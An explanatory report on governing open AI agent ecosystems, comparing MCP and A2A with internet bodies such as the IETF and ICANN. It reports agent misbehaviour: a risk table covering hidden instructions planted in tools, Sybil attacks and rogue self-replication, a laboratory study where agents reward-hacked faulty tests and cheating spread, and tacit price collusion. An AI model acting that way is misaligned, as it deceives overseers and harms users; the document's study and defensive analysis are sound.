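# Setting goals and assigning accountability for AI ecosystems with no central controller

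## Who governs the internet, and what AI services without an owner are

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as calling services or spending money, on someone's behalf. An open agent ecosystem forms when many parties run such agents and services and let them interact over public networks. Although each agent and service has an owner, no one owns or has authority over the whole ecosystem, so no firm or government can set a goal for all of it, order a change throughout it, or answer for everything that happens in it. The internet has been in much the same position for decades, and a few separate bodies have kept it working on common rules. Their record is the closest large precedent for governing agent ecosystems, though an imperfect one.

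### Agents, tools and protocols

An agent differs from a chatbot in having tools, which Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, defines as functions that an agent can call to access, analyse or modify something outside itself. With an email tool, for example, an agent can send an email that a language model alone could only draft. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, sorts tools into those for perception (searching the internet), reasoning (running a calculation) and action (editing a file, transferring money). Measuring use by downloads, Stein found that action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads show what developers were installing, and only indirectly what agents did.

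An agent works in a loop. The model receives an instruction and a list of available tools, and writes a request for one of them. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing its next step. One instruction can set off many rounds. In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), asking ChatGPT for help preparing for a meeting may trigger calls to a calendar, a messaging service, an email account and a document store.

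If one firm built the agent and another built the tool, the agent and tool need a protocol, a shared set of rules for exchanging messages. The most widely used one is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. Until then, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), every new data source required its own custom connection. Fifty applications and two hundred tools would need up to 10,000 connectors if each pair had its own, but only 250 pieces of software if all of them follow one protocol. A firm that wants agents to use its service writes an MCP server, a small program that lists the firm's tools and runs them on request. OpenAI, Anthropic's direct competitor, began supporting MCP across its products in March 2025, according to *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026), the closest study so far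 of the parallel with the internet.

Agents also call other agents. Google released a protocol for this, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025. A2A centres on the agent card, a structured file in which an agent's operator publishes what the agent can do and how to reach it. Other agents read the card and hand over tasks without a programmer first connecting the two. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol. Backing takes little effort, however, and Rijo's trade-press explainer *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use it. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) now hosts both MCP and A2A. It is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects.

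### An illustrative trip

In this invented example, a traveller tells her agent to book a flight to Lisbon and three nights in a hotel for no more than €900. Her agent reads the cards of an airline's agent and a hotel's agent, asks both for offers, picks a flight and a room, and tells a payment service to pay. A different firm runs each of these four systems, and each firm rents its AI model from yet another company.

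The traveller is the principal, meaning the person or organisation an agent acts for. The airline is the principal of its own agent. A firm that puts an agent or AI service into use is its deployer, and the trip involves four deployers. The traveller's instruction passes through a sequence of agents and services called the delegation chain.

Each party controls only its own piece. The airline can rewrite its agent's instructions or refuse to deal with the traveller's agent. The company that supplies the hotel's model can replace it overnight, and the hotel's agent may then answer the same question differently. The payment service can block a payment but cannot see the exchange that led to it. No party can inspect the whole chain or order the others to change. If the airline's agent moves the flight back by a day and the hotel's agent keeps the original dates, the traveller pays for an empty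 room, even though every agent may have followed its deployer's rules.

For the same reason, it is hard to work out afterwards what happened. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* argues that investigators in such cases need to reconstruct how authority and decision-making passed through the system, as well as which actions took place. It says existing rules assume human users, separate transactions and software that changes little.

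### The bodies that govern the internet

No company or government owns TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that carries data across the internet. *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, a Communications of the ACM post by Mallik Tatipamula of Ericsson and Vinton Cerf of Google, attributes the internet's worldwide trust and adoption to this neutrality. Several organisations are involved with the protocols, and their powers differ considerably in kind.

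The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes most internet protocols. It has no formal membership and reserves no seats for governments. Its working groups decide by rough consensus, which means participants must answer objections but don't need to agree unanimously, and votes don't settle the matter. The IETF cannot compel anyone to use its standards. Manufacturers and programmers follow them because products that ignore them may fail to connect with everything else.

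The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates domain names and the top level of internet addresses. It decides, for instance, whether a new ending such as .travel may exist alongside .com, and which organisation runs it. Its power comes from contracts. Computers everywhere look up names starting from one common root list, so a company that wants to run a new ending on that list has to accept ICANN's terms.

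Five regional registries distribute blocks of numerical internet addresses to network operators. They cover Africa, the Asia-Pacific, Europe and the Middle East, Latin America, and North America. Operators sign agreements with their registry, and other networks consult its records to judge whether a claim to an address is valid. Tatipamula and Cerf praise ICANN and the registries for open, transparent and fair allocation, though Cerf is an insider who helped design TCP/IP and once chaired ICANN's board.

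The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) is a membership body that writes standards for web pages, including those for visual layout and for making pages usable by people with disabilities. It publishes these standards as recommendations, which take effect when browser makers implement them. Some governments have also written its accessibility guidelines into law.

Browser makers and certificate authorities together decide which websites a browser treats as secure. A certificate authority issues digital certificates confirming that a site's encryption key belongs to its domain name, and each browser maker keeps a list of the authorities whose certificates its browser will accept. Browsers show a warning page to visitors when a site has no valid certificate, so an authority dropped from the main lists loses most of its certificate business. This is about as close as the internet comes to enforcement,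 and a few companies control it.

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) makes no binding decisions. Governments, companies, civil society groups and engineers meet there each year to exchange views, and any influence it has comes from bringing them together. The forum came out of a United Nations summit held in 2003 and 2005, which saw intense arguments about who should govern the internet, according to *The World Summit on the Information Society* by the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a civil society network. Its mandate was temporary, with renewals in 2010 and 2015, until the UN made it permanent in December 2025, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*.

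Arrangements of this sort are usually called multistakeholder governance, meaning that firms, engineers, civil society and governments all take part in making the rules, and governments don't decide alone. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), the same December resolution, calls cooperation among all these groups vital and adds international organisations, academics and young people to the list. The label covers very unequal practices, since it describes the IGF well but barely fits the browser makers' lists.

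Such bodies typically fail through capture or stalling. A body is captured when a party it is meant to govern, or to be independent of, gains control of it. This would happen if the largest airlines came to control the group that writes the rules for agents' refund messages. A captured body may still make decisions quickly and often. A body stalls when it keeps working without making the decision it was set up to make, even if its meetings are well attended. The refund group would have stalled if it met for a decade and never published the rules.

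### Why compare agents with the internet

TCP/IP let computers of different makes, running different operating systems, exchange data in one format. MCP and A2A do the same for agents and tools from different firms. Ownership is scattered in both cases. Bucknall and colleagues argue that network effects drive the adoption of both, because the benefit of joining grows with the number of parties that have already joined. Most travellers' agents could not find a hotel whose agent used only a private message format, so the hotel has a commercial reason to adopt the common one even though no law requires it.

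Even when adopting a protocol is voluntary, someone still approves its official text. Developers may depart from that text, but once thousands of others have built on it, their systems can no longer communicate with the rest if they do. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that whoever defines the specification exercises significant power over the ecosystem without holding any formal authority. This applies as much to the IETF as to the people who maintain MCP, and it is the best reason to expect the internet's experience to carry over to AI ecosystems. Wherever a standard spreads this way, questions arise about who writes the rules, who can remove the rule-writers, and what happens to developers who don't adopt the standard.

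The parallel is weaker on funding and origins. The US Department of Defense paid for most of the early internet, whose users were a small and largely academic community. Private companies pay for agent protocols and, according to the same study, may regard them as commercial assets. Public funding also gave the early network something close to a central controller. On 1 January 1983 the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, shut off its old protocol permanently, leaving only TCP/IP in operation. No one could order such a switch for MCP. Its maintainers can publish a new version, but thousands of independent operators will decide when, or whether, to adopt it.

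Another difference is speed of growth. Bucknall and colleagues compare Stein's count of over 70,000 potential MCP servers, about 15 months after launch, with the roughly two decades the internet took to reach a similar number of hosts, or connected computers. But that count was of unverified candidates. Stein narrowed 73,338 candidates to 19,388 verified servers, offering 177,436 tools in total, by removing duplicates, projects that no user had endorsed, pages that turned out to be documentation or unrelated code, and servers without clearly described tools. Some of the discarded projects were probably real servers that nobody had noticed, and the count never included servers inside companies, so the true number is uncertain in both directions.

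An MCP server is also much smaller than a 1980s host. A host was a machine that an institution had to buy and maintain, whereas an MCP server can be a few pages of code. By February 2026, AI tools had helped write 62% of new servers. The server count is therefore good evidence of how fast people publish connections for agents, but weak evidence of how much anyone depends on them.

More recent figures for use point the same way. Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), who lead the MCP project, report in *Two Years of MCP Builders* that monthly downloads of the MCP development kits, the code libraries programmers use to build servers and clients, rose from more than 90 million in November 2025 to more than 700 million a year later. These figures don't count users, because automated systems download the same library repeatedly. Calls to tools are a closer measure of actual use. According to the Agentic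 AI Foundation, ChatGPT users made 98 times as many calls through MCP in August 2026 as in January. The internet's institutions developed over years in which their mistakes affected a small community, but agent protocols have had almost no such period.

The deepest difference is that an agent chooses between actions, while a packet, the unit in which the internet carries data, does not. Routers read a packet's address and pass it along, and the network's designers deliberately left everything else to the computers at the edges. The traveller's agent, told to stay under €900, may accept a non-refundable fare or hand part of the job to another agent she has never heard of. A protocol can fix the format of the message that accepts the fare, but it can't determine whether accepting it was sensible or within her instructions.

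A domain name lookup returns the address registered for that exact name. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) observes that finding a suitable AI agent is more like using a search engine, because some system has to interpret what the user wants and rank the candidates. Whoever does the ranking can steer a traveller towards one hotel over another, whereas ICANN has no such power over the names it coordinates.

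People and programs at the edges of the internet have always chosen their own actions, including fraud and computer worms, and the IETF and ICANN mostly left such conduct to courts and police. Internet governance is therefore a stronger precedent for message formats, names and proof of identity than for the behaviour of whoever is using them. Bucknall and colleagues add that human susceptibility to scams stays fairly stable over time, whereas developers frequently update the models inside agents. A trick that fools the hotel's agent in March may fail in June, and a different one may work by then.

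## Finding the risks that no single firm can control

A rule only works if somebody can carry it out. Before writing rules for an agent ecosystem, it helps to sort the possible failures into those one firm can prevent alone, those several firms could prevent together, and those nobody can currently stop.

### Three tiers of common governance

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, sorts agent systems by the minimum set of rules that binds any two of their agents.

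Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. An insurer whose agents pass claims to one another can inspect all the agents, rewrite their instructions and shut them down. Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, which they negotiate among themselves or accept from a platform. A marketplace can suspend a seller's agent for breaking its terms, but the sellers can't inspect each other's agents. In open environments, agents meet without any common agreement, and no one vouches for unfamiliar agents. Each step away from singular governance keeps the earlier risks, adds new ones, and puts more of the remedies outside the deployer's control.

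A firm can change tier without noticing. If a hotel built its booking assistant for human customers and a customer sends an agent, the hotel is dealing with software it knows nothing about. One task can also span tiers. In the Lisbon trip, the card network's rules bind the banks and merchants, so the payment falls under federated governance. But if the traveller's agent found the hotel by reading an agent card on the public web, its negotiation with the hotel falls in the open tier.

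Open environments are still a small part of business use. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found mostly internal productivity agents and tightly restricted customer-service agents, and few deliberate connections between agents.

### Failures in the open tier

The table lists the main failures that Reid and colleagues describe for open environments. They call the shared systems through which agents interact, such as registries, marketplaces and reputation services, the "substrate".

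| Failure | What happens | Who can act | What falls to nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infection through shared tools | A tool in a public registry returns hidden instructions, and agents that obey them pass them on | Publishers can sign their tools, registries can withdraw them, and deployers can treat tool output as untrusted | Halting a spread that crosses several platforms |
| Sybil attack | One party poses as many agents, for example to praise itself | Platforms can tie their own agents to a person or firm | Issuing identities to agents that people host themselves |
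| Substrate capture | Agents with money or reputation gain influence over shared systems and use it to gain more | A reputation service can cap or reset scores | Correcting prices and other effects outside any one service |
| Emergent collective agency | A group of agents acquires abilities or goals that none of them has alone | Deployers can limit whom their agents deal with | Watching the whole population for signs of it |
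| Rogue replication | An agent copies itself, obtains computing power and keeps running after its task ends | Deployers can cap spending and copies in advance | Shutting down copies that have already spread |
| Legibility collapse | Agents drift into message formats that people can't read | Deployers can require a readable explanation with each message | Keeping messages readable across the ecosystem |

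The evidence behind these rows is uneven. Infection is the best documented risk. Researchers counted 506 attempts to plant instructions within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Other researchers traced Moltbook's more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. A large number of agents is therefore poor evidence of many independent opinions, though it doesn't prove fraud, since one person may legitimately run many agents. On collective abilities, *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) points to agents judged safe that carried out cyberattacks by dividing harmless-looking subtasks among themselves. Substrate capture is mostly a forecast, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet observed it at scale.

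Engineers know how to do most of the work in the last column. Stock exchanges, for example, use circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too far. A similar pause for agents would have to work across registries, marketplaces and identity services with different owners. No standards body has brought those owners together, and it is unclear whether an operator that triggered the pause would be protected from liability for the disruption.

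### Three questions to ask about each failure

A firm may have the power to stop a failure but not know about it or not want to stop it. Sorting failures therefore means asking who could see each one, who could stop it, and who has a reason to.

If the same firm is the answer to all three questions, it can be left to deal with the problem. If one firm could see the failure and another could stop it, they need a way to share information. If the firm that could stop it gains nothing by doing so, it needs an incentive, such as a contract term or legal liability. If one of the questions has no answer, a rule for existing firms won't be enough, because someone first has to build the missing capacity.

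The deployer of the traveller's agent should be accountable for the failure in which the airline's agent moves the flight by a day and the hotel's agent keeps the old dates. The traveller's agent receives both confirmations, so it can compare them before paying, and its deployer wants to keep her as a customer. The hotel has less reason to check, since it earns the same if the room stays empty. An easy remedy is to require bookings to arrive as forms with fixed fields. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company chatbot that requests a flight to Sydney in an ordinary sentence. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. An empty "departure airport" field on a form would have made the booking agent stop and ask.

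Suppose instead that several airlines' pricing agents each learn that rivals match every price cut, and so stop cutting. Fares settle at a high level without the agents exchanging any messages. Reid and colleagues cite Assad and colleagues' evidence from German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets of two or three competitors after they adopted pricing algorithms simpler than these agents. Each airline could find the pattern in its own agent's records and end it, but the airline profits from it. Travellers have good reason to object but see only the fare. A marketplace could compare prices across sellers, but outside one there may be nobody in a position to do so.

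The registry that lists a poisoned fare-comparison tool can inspect and remove it, and has a reputation to protect, so it can be responsible for prevention. But no single firm can be responsible for recovery, because the registry can't reach agents that have already passed the tool's instructions on, and each affected firm sees only a small oddity in its own system.

The hardest case is one in which no agent does anything wrong and each does exactly what its principal asked. For example, thousands of travellers' agents book the same cheap hotel, the hotel raises its price, and the agents all rush to the next cheapest. Each hotel sees its own surge in demand, but none sees the whole market or could stabilise it alone.

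### The arithmetic of a chain

Small error rates also add up along a delegation chain. Suppose the traveller buys insurance too, so that her trip depends on five services, each correct 99% of the time. If all five must succeed and their failures are independent, the chance of a correct trip is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951.

About one trip in twenty goes wrong, even though every firm meets its own 99% standard. For 99% of trips to go right, each service could fail only about once in 500 tasks, instead of once in 100.

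Google's engineers plan for this with the rule of thumb that anything a service critically depends on should be ten times as reliable as the service itself (*The Calculus of Service Availability*, Communications of the ACM). A company can impose that target on its own teams, but the traveller's agent can't impose it on an airline and may not even know how reliable the airline's agent is. *Availability with dependencies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes the same difficulty with internet routing, which many services rely on without knowing which networks carry their traffic or what the operators of those networks promise.

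Multiplying the success rates of each step predicts a chain's success rate well when those rates are accurate. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) tested chains of four unrelated questions. For one set of maths problems, multiplying the measured accuracies predicted that 39.2% of chains would succeed, and 38.0% did. Multiplying the model's own stated confidence gave predictions that were far too high, at 65% to 91% across the four conditions tested, when actual success rates were 29% to 42%. If each firm in a chain overstates its reliability, users could overestimate the chain's reliability in the same way.

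### When the services share a model

If the five services all rent the same AI model, their failures are no longer independent. If every failure comes from the model and hits all five services at once, the whole chain succeeds 99% of the time. If half of each service's failures come from the shared model and half are its own, the chain succeeds about 97% of the time. Correlated failures make the chain more reliable on average because they fall on the same trips, so fewer trips fail.

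*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap of this kind. It tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked software tasks. On the longest chains, the success rate was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the individual pass rates. Part of the gap probably comes from the test's design, since an agent could often finish a chain without completing every nominal step. A single agent worked through each chain, so the result is weak evidence about chains that cross firms.

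The danger of a shared model appears when many people depend on it at once. If 10,000 such trips are booked each day and failures are independent, about 490 go wrong daily, and airlines and hotels can staff their help desks accordingly. If failures are fully shared, the average falls to 100 a day, but all 10,000 trips could fail on one day in 100 and none on the other 99. Sharing a model also weakens checking. When a booking agent and a checker each err 1% of the time, both miss the same mistake about once in 10,000 bookings if their errors are independent, but once in 100 if they have identical blind spots.

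Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two of the 71 models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimated that ten agents running on one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. At the correlation measured between different models, ten agents would be equivalent to only about 2.2. Choosing models that behave differently, and not just models from different companies, could reduce shared errors further. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*,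 found that the pairs of models with the least similar patterns in their text had about half as much excess shared failure as the most similar pairs.

The effect of such similarity depends on what the agents have been told. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) put AI traders into a simulated market. When the traders had accurate information, adding more of them brought prices closer to the asset's true value. The researchers then gave every trader the same false commentary, which claimed that the true value was 25–30% lower than it appeared. With only AI traders in the market, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline. This risk scores poorly on the three questions because each deployer knows which model it uses, but in an open environment nobody can see how many others use the same one.

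### How cheating spread in a laboratory network

Agents can also go wrong because of what they see other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counted once for each round they worked. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem.

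Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

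Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same OpenAI model. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest work. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, 12% were cheating after the same number of rounds. On the second problem no agents cheated, so the spread depended on the task even in the laboratory.

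Vaid changed what agents saw while leaving the models untouched, so these results are strong evidence that testing an agent alone can miss how it will behave among other agents. They don't show how often cheating would spread in an open ecosystem, where agents run on different models, do different jobs and seldom see the steps behind each other's work. The traveller's agent, for example, sees the hotel's offer but not how it was produced. The closest real equivalents to this experiment are shared code repositories and public tool registries, where agents do reuse one another's work.

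The laboratory also had a person who could see every agent and every link, and an open ecosystem does not. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance. Both remedies need somebody to run the shared record. A repository's maintainers could adopt them now, but no one could do so for messages that strangers' agents send each other directly.

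### Does the ecosystem really lack a controller?

A handful of companies supply most of the leading models, cloud computing and app platforms, so one could object that the ecosystem does have owners, who could set conditions for everyone who depends on them. A model supplier can cut off a customer, a cloud company can switch off a server, and a registry can delist a tool. Payment firms are gaining similar leverage. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent made a purchase.

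These powers are real, and the three questions should be put to such companies first. But, as in the Lisbon trip, each company controls only its own piece, and its customers can often leave. If a model supplier cuts off the hotel, the hotel can switch to another supplier. Some people avoid the large platforms altogether by running agents on their own machines with open-source software such as OpenClaw. Reid and colleagues note that nobody issues identities to these self-hosted agents, and that commercial platforms have no incentive to issue them to agents they don't control. They also conclude that no operator could halt a spreading failure alone.

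The large companies could do more if they acted together, but they would need to agree on what to stop and when, and the ecosystem lacks such an agreement. Alternatively, one platform might end up carrying most agent traffic. Its terms of service would then bind nearly everyone, and much of the open tier would turn into federated governance under a private rule-maker. The platform would be responsible for more of the failures, but it would have little reason to stop the ones it profited from.

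## Agreeing on objectives

Firms need some agreement on what they want from the ecosystem before they can agree on which failures to stop. People use "goal" for three different things here, and only one of them is within the power of a body that cannot give orders.

### Instructions, properties and outcomes

An agent's instructions are the simplest kind of goal. For example, a traveller tells an agent to book three nights in Lisbon for under €900, while an airline tells its agent to sell seats at a good price. Principals and deployers set these goals, which often conflict. No outside body needs to reconcile them, just as a telephone company doesn't need to settle its callers' arguments.

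Designers also have goals for the properties of a protocol. They may want every booking message to name a departure airport, or every payment request to show who authorised it. Whoever approves the specification can decide on these goals, and anyone can read the messages to check whether the goals are met.

Finally, people want outcomes from the ecosystem as a whole, such as fair prices, few stranded travellers and no harm to bystanders. These outcomes depend on what thousands of independent parties do, so a body with no authority over those parties can announce such a goal but can't bring it about.

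*A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) makes a similar distinction for the internet. An organisation's mission is what it sets out to do, and its goal is what it hopes to achieve by doing it. The IETF's goal is to "make the Internet work better", an outcome it can only hope for. It does control the technical documents it writes, and its mission is to write good, relevant ones that influence how people design, use and manage the network.

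### What narrow mandates produced

Alvestrand's statement, RFC 3935, limits the IETF's scope. The IETF works on protocols and practices that it expects people to use widely on the internet or build into the internet's infrastructure. It should not take the lead on a standard if it lacks the competence to write a sound one and can't gather that competence. It accepts responsibility for every aspect of the protocols it takes ownership of, and leaves alone those that other organisations maintain.

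Alvestrand defines a standard as a description of how to do a certain thing, for people who want to do it. Under the mission statement, the IETF neither requires anyone to use a standard nor polices its use, yet its protocols carry most internet traffic. This small scope probably helped engineers from rival companies reach agreement, because they could agree on the format of a message without agreeing on what people should use it for.

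A narrow mandate can still embody values. Alvestrand writes that neither the internet nor the IETF is value-neutral, and that the ideas the IETF favours include decentralised control and power for users at the edges of the network. In 2020 the Internet Architecture Board, a committee of senior engineers that advises the IETF, went further in RFC 8890, Nottingham's *The Internet is for End Users*. It argues that the IETF should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties. End users here include people who never touch a system but feel its effects, such as someone in a photograph that software processes, or someone who walks into a room full of sensors.

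RFC 8890 is an opinion of the board and has no force as a standard. It gave working group members an argument they could raise, but it placed no new duty on companies. It also leaves each working group to decide what counts as a "negative impact on end users", adding only that asserting harm isn't enough.

One of Nottingham's more concrete suggestions is to give the user's own software a defined role in the standard. Web standards do this for the browser. A website gets limited access to the user's machine, and several companies make browsers that fill the same role, so users can switch between them fairly easily. This gives browser makers a reason to consider what users need. Many internet-connected household devices have no equivalent and work only with the manufacturer's own software. A travel protocol could likewise define the traveller's agent as a separate role from the seller's, so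 that she could switch agents without losing access to any hotel. Protocol designers can write that property into a specification, but they can only urge people to "put travellers first".

*Mission, Commitments and Core Values*, the first article of ICANN's bylaws, limits ICANN to its mission of keeping the internet's systems of unique names and numbers stable and secure. ICANN may not regulate the services that use those names or the content they carry. For example, it can coordinate the name of a hotel's website but has no mandate to judge the reviews on it.

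Within those limits, the same article lets ICANN negotiate and enforce agreements, including commitments in the public interest, so a company that signs a contract to run a domain ending has to keep to it. Parties can use review procedures to challenge ICANN for exceeding its mission. However, nobody can challenge contracts that were already in force on 1 October 2016, or later ones on much the same terms, on that ground.

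### What broad mandates produced

At a UN summit in Tunis in 2005, governments adopted a much wider definition. The summit text, published by the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, defines internet governance as governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles", developing and applying shared principles, rules and programmes that shape how the internet evolves and how people use it. Use of the internet includes almost everything, so the text also covers spam, cybercrime and the price of connections. Under the text, authority over public policy is "the sovereign right of States", business has an important role in technical and economic matters, and civil society matters especially at community level.

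Governments agreed on two processes in Tunis. The first, "enhanced cooperation", was meant to let all governments carry out their policy role on an equal footing without interfering in daily technical work. The UN Secretary-General was to start it by the end of March 2006 and involve all the relevant organisations. The second, the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), may discuss issues and, where appropriate, make recommendations, but has no oversight function.

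Enhanced cooperation has clearly stalled. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly reaffirmed the idea again, and was still referring back to a working group that had been asked to recommend how to implement it. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) hasn't stalled in this sense, because it was never meant to make decisions. It has grown steadily as a place for discussion, and more than 170 national, regional and youth forums now exist alongside it.

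The most ambitious attempt at shared principles came in São Paulo in April 2014, after revelations about mass surveillance by US intelligence agencies. According to RIPE NCC's *NETmundial Concludes With Multistakeholder Statement*, about 1,480 people from 97 countries took part, some remotely, and adopted the outcome by consensus. The statement of NETmundial (2014) is non-binding and covers privacy, free expression and open standards, among other topics. Participants could not agree on whether to mention net neutrality, the idea that network operators should treat all traffic alike, and left it for later. Consensus on principles is easier to reach when no one will be able to show who has broken them, and participants also postponed any indicators for measuring whether anyone applied these.

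NETmundial did set a target date for one aim, urging that the US government's supervision of the internet's core naming and numbering functions end by September 2015. The handover took place in October 2016. But the US Commerce Department, which had the power to end this supervision, had announced before the meeting that it intended to do so, so NETmundial added support to a decision already made.

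The General Assembly's review in December 2025 made the IGF permanent and reaffirmed the 2005 definition. Its firmest instructions were for the UN's own offices, which had to maintain the forum's secretariat, report on the forum's progress each year and map existing UN programmes that train people in AI. Member states mostly "noted" and "welcomed" AI governance work under way elsewhere.

Part of that work was the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) calls it the first universal forum on the subject under a General Assembly mandate, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law, while the statements of Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, didn't mention human rights.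 *Dialogue as Governance* considers commitments possible on only one recurring theme, access to AI technology. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the meeting closed with a call for an inclusive and collaborative system, and that 40 experts had completed a scientific assessment in three months. Neither account records a decision binding on states or companies. The Dialogue resumes in New York in May 2027.

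A narrow mandate makes agreement easier, but a body can make its agreements binding only if it controls something others need. ICANN can enforce its contracts because companies need a place on the common root list. The IETF's mandate is as narrow as ICANN's, but it compels nobody. The UN forums had neither a narrow mandate nor control of something others needed, and they also took on harder questions. They may have done some good by keeping hostile governments and engineers talking to each other, which a count of binding decisions wouldn't show.

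### Should governments set the public objectives?

The governments that met in Tunis had principled reasons for their position, as well as an interest in it. Governments are legally and politically accountable for protecting human rights, as the mixed gathering at NETmundial accepted. They can also compel unwilling companies to cooperate. A poor country has the same formal standing as a rich one in the General Assembly, but its engineers may be unable to afford to attend a technical body's meetings.

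Chinese officials have pressed this case for AI. China's Cyberspace Administration hosted a session at the 2025 IGF where speakers called for coordinated global governance, ideally under the UN (Digital Watch, *Global consensus grows on inclusive and cooperative AI governance at IGF 2025*, 2025). UN Secretary-General António Guterres also asked for a global mechanism when he opened the Geneva Dialogue. At another IGF session, internet policy specialist Alejandro Pisanty asked why OpenAI, Google and Meta would ever agree to limit themselves (Digital Watch, *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice*, 2025). His question supports the case for compulsion, but he wanted to apply existing rules on automated systems before inventing new ones.

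A keynote speech published by the Internet Governance Project (2024) makes the opposing case. The speaker argues that 193 states will fragment the digital space if each asserts sovereignty over it, and that states are themselves among the main sources of censorship, espionage and sabotage. Institutions outside the state system already govern names and addresses tolerably well. The speaker considers the Tunis definition a mistake because the internet community welcomed wording that gave governments the superior role, but would still leave violent crime, ransomware and commercial fraud to the state.

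Many people hold a position between these two. *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance* (Komaitis, 2023) argues that neither states nor businesses can govern AI alone. Many governments agree, at least in public. Digital Watch's *Morning session* reports that speakers at the UN review meeting in December 2025 repeatedly praised the multistakeholder approach. The keynote makes a good objection, that inviting everyone doesn't settle who decides or how. Any organisation can consult widely and still keep the decision for itself.

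The speaker also laughs at the idea of global AI governance, arguing that AI has no central root zone and so nothing that would give a governing body leverage over everyone involved. The speaker said this in June 2024, five months before Anthropic released MCP. Common protocols now provide some leverage, because an agent that ignores the shared message format can't deal with others. This leverage can enforce requirements that show up in the messages themselves, but it can't ensure fair prices, since airlines could follow the format and still keep fares high. For such objectives, law is the main means of compulsion, and each government's law mostly reaches the deployers within its own territory.

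This suggests a division of labour in which legislatures decide which harms are unacceptable and who pays for them, and technical bodies decide which properties a protocol needs so that firms can comply. The border between the two will always be disputed. As Nottingham concedes, engineers who think they are making purely technical decisions are also defining what people can do online. For instance, a legal right to cancel is hard to use if a booking protocol has no message for cancelling.

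### Proposals for agent ecosystems

William Drake, another speaker at the session with Pisanty, warned against assuming that demand for international AI governance exists just because the technology and its problems do. He wanted people to specify what needs governing and to map which properties of the internet apply to which uses of AI. Renata Mielli, who coordinates Brazil's internet steering committee, pointed out that one such property, net neutrality, may not apply directly to AI systems because they are inherently non-neutral. The traveller's agent, for example, is useful because it ranks some hotels above others.

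In September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity, announced a memo based on a workshop it had held in Paris with the Brookings Institution. The memo, *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, sets out five areas for action. The table pairs each area with an example measure and the parties best placed to act.

| Area | What the memo calls for | A possible measure | Who could act |
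|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | Standard agent IDs and model registries | Share of transactions in which both agents have a valid ID | Platforms for their own agents, but nobody yet for self-hosted ones |
| Evaluate | Tests of how agents behave with other agents | How often agents collude in a published scenario | Developers and outside testers |
| Monitor | Continuous monitoring and automatic containment | Time from first warning to containment | Each platform internally, but nobody across platforms |
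| Report | Ways to report incidents before they spread | Time from incident to report | Deployers, once someone is ready to receive the reports |
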